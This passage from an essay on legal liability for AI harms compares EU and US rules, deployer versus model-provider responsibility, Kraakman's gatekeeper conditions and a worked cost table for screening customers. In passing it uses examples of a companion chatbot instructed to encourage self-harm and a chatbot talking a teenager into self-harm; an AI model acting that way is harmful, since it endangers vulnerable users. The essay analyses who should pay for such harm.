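Distributors and marketplaces face a weaker rule than shops in Washington or New Jersey. They become liable when nobody can identify a responsible company, so they can escape liability by identifying one, even if it has no money. Suppose an Estonian start-up with $50,000 launches a companion chatbot, gives it instructions that lead it to encourage self-harm, and dissolves after a user is hurt. The model provider would argue that the fault lay in the start-up's instructions rather than its model. A distributor could name the start-up, which might leave the user with nobody to collect from.

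When the liable companies are insolvent or have ceased to exist, the directive allows EU countries to compensate victims through a national scheme, preferably one that taxpayers do not fund. It does not require them to create one, so victims may still go uncompensated.

The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a start-up builds a paid app on an exempt model, a victim can claim from the start-up but not from the model's developer. The exemption may not cover a large company that gives a model away to attract customers to its paid services, since that could count as commercial activity. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a Southeast Asian firm that builds a medical chatbot on an American company's open model. The local firm's liability is fairly clear, but the American company's remains unsettled.

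Much of the harm that judgment-proof deployers cause falls outside the directive, which covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is not liable under the directive for money the agent loses. The same limit excludes most phone fraud. A voice-cloning tool that works as intended may not be defective either, even if a criminal uses it to make calls.

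A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue over careless use of AI, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discussed the resulting gaps with Jahangir in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026). *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Parliament was divided that October over bringing such rules back.

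### The AI LEAD Act

The closest American proposal is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let individuals, state attorneys general and the federal government sue developers over defective design or inadequate warnings. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it. Foreign developers would have to appoint an agent in the United States to receive court papers, which would address the problem with serving court papers that delayed Bolger's case.

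The bill does not appear to have passed either house. Unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again. For now, American victims have to rely on state law, which often leaves it unclear whether software is a product. The early ruling against Google in the Character.AI litigation gave them some encouragement, though no trial followed.

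### Should the deployer alone pay?

There is a good argument for holding only the deployer liable. A deployer chooses what its product is for, writes the model's instructions and can test the result on its own customers. A model provider with a million deployers as customers cannot do this for all of them. If the provider had to pay for their mistakes, it would raise its prices, and careful deployers would pay for the mistakes of careless ones.

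Insurance costs strengthen the case against strict liability for companies that distribute AI. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that these companies' liability insurance would often pay for injuries that victims' own health insurance already covers. Customers would ultimately pay for both policies, so strict liability could leave them worse off even if it made AI somewhat safer. The argument also counts against strict liability for deployers, and it is weaker for victims who are uninsured or whose losses no ordinary policy covers.

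Another version leaves the matter to contracts. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* proposes protecting AI companies from lawsuits if they and their business customers agree in advance on who bears which risks. The agreements could include compensation for bystanders. One reader replied that the hard question is what happens to an injured person who has no contract with anybody. The objection is sound when deployers are judgment-proof, because a company with $50,000 can promise to compensate bystanders and still be unable to pay them.

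### Should the model provider share liability?

A model provider earns money from every deployer, knows its model better than they do and can fix a fault for all of them at once. If a model gives dangerous medical advice, correcting the model once is much cheaper than having a thousand start-ups each try to filter out the advice. Sharing liability gives the provider a reason to make that correction.

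Shared liability usually works as it does in the EU, where the victim can claim the full amount from either company and the two divide the cost afterwards. When the deployer has no money, the provider pays the whole amount, as it would under fallback liability. The two rules differ only when the deployer can pay, in which case sharing could make the deployer less careful unless the provider can recover the deployer's share.

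Sharing liability therefore makes most sense when a flaw in the model caused the harm. It is harder to justify when a solvent deployer misused a sound model, because the victim can collect from the deployer and the provider could have done little to prevent the harm.

### Should the provider pay only as a fallback?

Fallback liability would leave solvent deployers fully responsible. It would also give the provider a reason to keep good records and to ask risky customers for insurance or a bond. By the time of Bolger's case, Amazon already required sellers above a certain size to carry liability insurance that also covered Amazon. A model provider could set similar requirements without a regulator having to work out the right amount of coverage for every kind of app.

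The drawback is that a provider would have to pay even when it had taken every reasonable precaution. It might respond by refusing every customer without assets, including thousands of honest start-ups.

A narrower rule would make the provider pay only if it had skipped required checks, such as verifying the customer's identity and acting on complaints. This gives providers certainty and lets them serve small firms without being liable for all the harm those firms cause. The FCC's dispute with Telnyx shows why a regulator should specify the checks in advance. But if a provider does the checks and a customer still causes harm, the victim gets nothing. Providers also have little reason to do more than the rule requires.

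### Kraakman's four conditions

Reinier Kraakman, an American law professor, worked out in *Gatekeepers* (1986) when it makes sense to penalise one party for failing to stop another's wrongdoing. He set four conditions:

1. The wrongdoing is serious, and practicable penalties do not deter the wrongdoer.
2. The gatekeeper does not have enough reason of its own to prevent it.
3. The gatekeeper can prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever other suppliers are available.
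4. The law can get the gatekeeper to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Judgment-proof fraudsters clearly meet the first condition and solvent deployers generally don't. This favours holding providers liable only as a fallback, rather than making them share liability in every case. The second condition probably holds too. Providers worry about their reputations and already check some customers, but they earn fees from a deployer while strangers suffer most of the harm.

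The third condition is the main difficulty. A robocaller who loses access to the phone network has no other way to make calls, so carriers can be effective gatekeepers. An Amazon seller can move to another marketplace but will lose many customers, since Amazon handled about half of American online spending when the California court ruled. The owner of an undressing app can switch to an open-weight model and may lose nothing. Model providers come closest to meeting this condition for uses that need the newest models.

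Whether they meet the fourth depends on what they have to detect. They can check a passport cheaply, but it may be impossible to tell that an ordinary sales script will be used in a fraudulent call, because the text can be identical to an honest company's.

Kraakman's conditions concern prevention. A provider that can't prevent harm might still be a convenient source of compensation, but liability then works only as insurance for victims, and Geistfeld's objection to its cost becomes much stronger.

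### Checks on 10,000 customers

An invented example illustrates the third and fourth conditions. A provider has 10,000 customers, of whom 100 will each cause $50,000 of harm, or $5 million in total. Checking everyone costs $40 per customer, or $400,000. The checks stop 60 of the 100 harmful customers, preventing $3 million of harm. They also wrongly reject 198 customers, 2% of the honest ones, whose business is worth $5,000 each, for a loss of another $990,000.

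The checks therefore cost $1.39 million and produce a net gain of $1.61 million if everyone they stop gives up. The gain shrinks as more harmful customers switch to another provider or an open-weight model, because they still cause harm.

| Displacement | Harm prevented | Cost of checks and wrongful refusals | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $3,000,000 | $1,390,000 | $1,610,000 gain |
| 25% | $2,250,000 | $1,390,000 | $860,000 gain |
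| 50% | $1,500,000 | $1,390,000 | $110,000 gain |
| About 54% | $1,390,000 | $1,390,000 | Nil |
| 75% | $750,000 | $1,390,000 | $640,000 loss |

No displacement rate has been published, so the row closest to reality is unknown. The table may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that rejected honest customers never find another supplier. If half of them did, the gain at 50% displacement would be $605,000. If honest and harmful customers switched at the same rate, the checks would be worthwhile up to a displacement rate of about 80%.

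The result is just as sensitive to how common harmful customers are. With no displacement, the checks break even when about 47 in 10,000 customers are harmful. If only 20 were harmful and the checks stopped 12 of them, the checks would cost about $1.4 million and prevent $600,000 of harm. This is a strong reason to concentrate checks on riskier uses, such as automated calling, instead of applying them to everyone with an API key.

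### Over-refusal

Liability may not lead a provider to choose the checks that are best for everybody. Suppose the provider makes a $500 profit on each customer. If only deployers are liable, it won't run the checks, because they would cost it $400,000 plus $129,000 in lost profit on the 258 customers it turns away, and it would gain nothing from preventing harm.

If the provider has fallback liability and none of the harmful customers can pay, the checks cut its bill from $5 million to $2 million, so it will run them. It will do so even at 75% displacement, when the checks do more harm than good overall, because someone else is liable for what rejected customers do with another company's model.

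A provider that is liable for harm its customers cause may also screen them too strictly. A stricter check might stop ten more harmful customers but reject 600 more honest ones. The provider would avoid $500,000 in liability and lose about $300,000 in profit, so it would adopt the check, even though the lost business was worth $3 million in total. Most of the people it turned away would have little money or history.

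A rule that makes the provider liable only for skipping set checks avoids most of this, because refusing more people gives the provider no further protection. But victims of the 40 harmful customers who got through would have to bear the $2 million themselves. Under fallback liability, the provider would pay and could recover the money by charging each remaining customer about $205. That is trivial for a firm that spends thousands of dollars a month on a model, but it might put off a student or a hobbyist.

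### Market concentration

A large provider can absorb a $50,000 claim and spread the cost of a compliance department over millions of accounts, but a small one may not be able to. Either form of fallback liability could therefore strengthen the few companies that already dominate the top of the supply chain. Those companies also sell finished products that compete with their customers' apps, so they could use a vague duty to refuse suspicious customers as an excuse to refuse rivals.

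Clear checks, written reasons and an independent review would limit that abuse. Small providers are a harder problem. Exempting them would help competition but give rejected deployers somewhere to go, which raises displacement. Including them doesn't guarantee that victims get paid, because a small reseller can be as judgment-proof as its customers, as Every1 Telecom probably was. A fallback rule would have to reach the next solvent company up the chain or require small resellers to post security.

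### General-purpose tools

Many people find it unfair to blame the maker of a general-purpose tool for what a customer does with it. A spreadsheet company, for example, does not pay for its users' frauds. Courts have drawn similar lines in product liability cases. Pennsylvania courts exempted finance companies whose part in supplying a product was merely "tangential", and the Texas judges in McMillan's case treated newspapers, advertising agencies and shippers the same way.

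A model provider resembles those companies only in some cases. When a chatbot talks a teenager into self-harm, the model produced the harmful words, and the provider decided how to train it and what it should refuse. It is therefore reasonable to treat the model as a defective component, even if the deployer has gone bankrupt. When a fraudster uses a model to write a polite sales script, the harm comes from the false caller ID and the stolen money, so phone carriers and payment companies are better gatekeepers than the provider.
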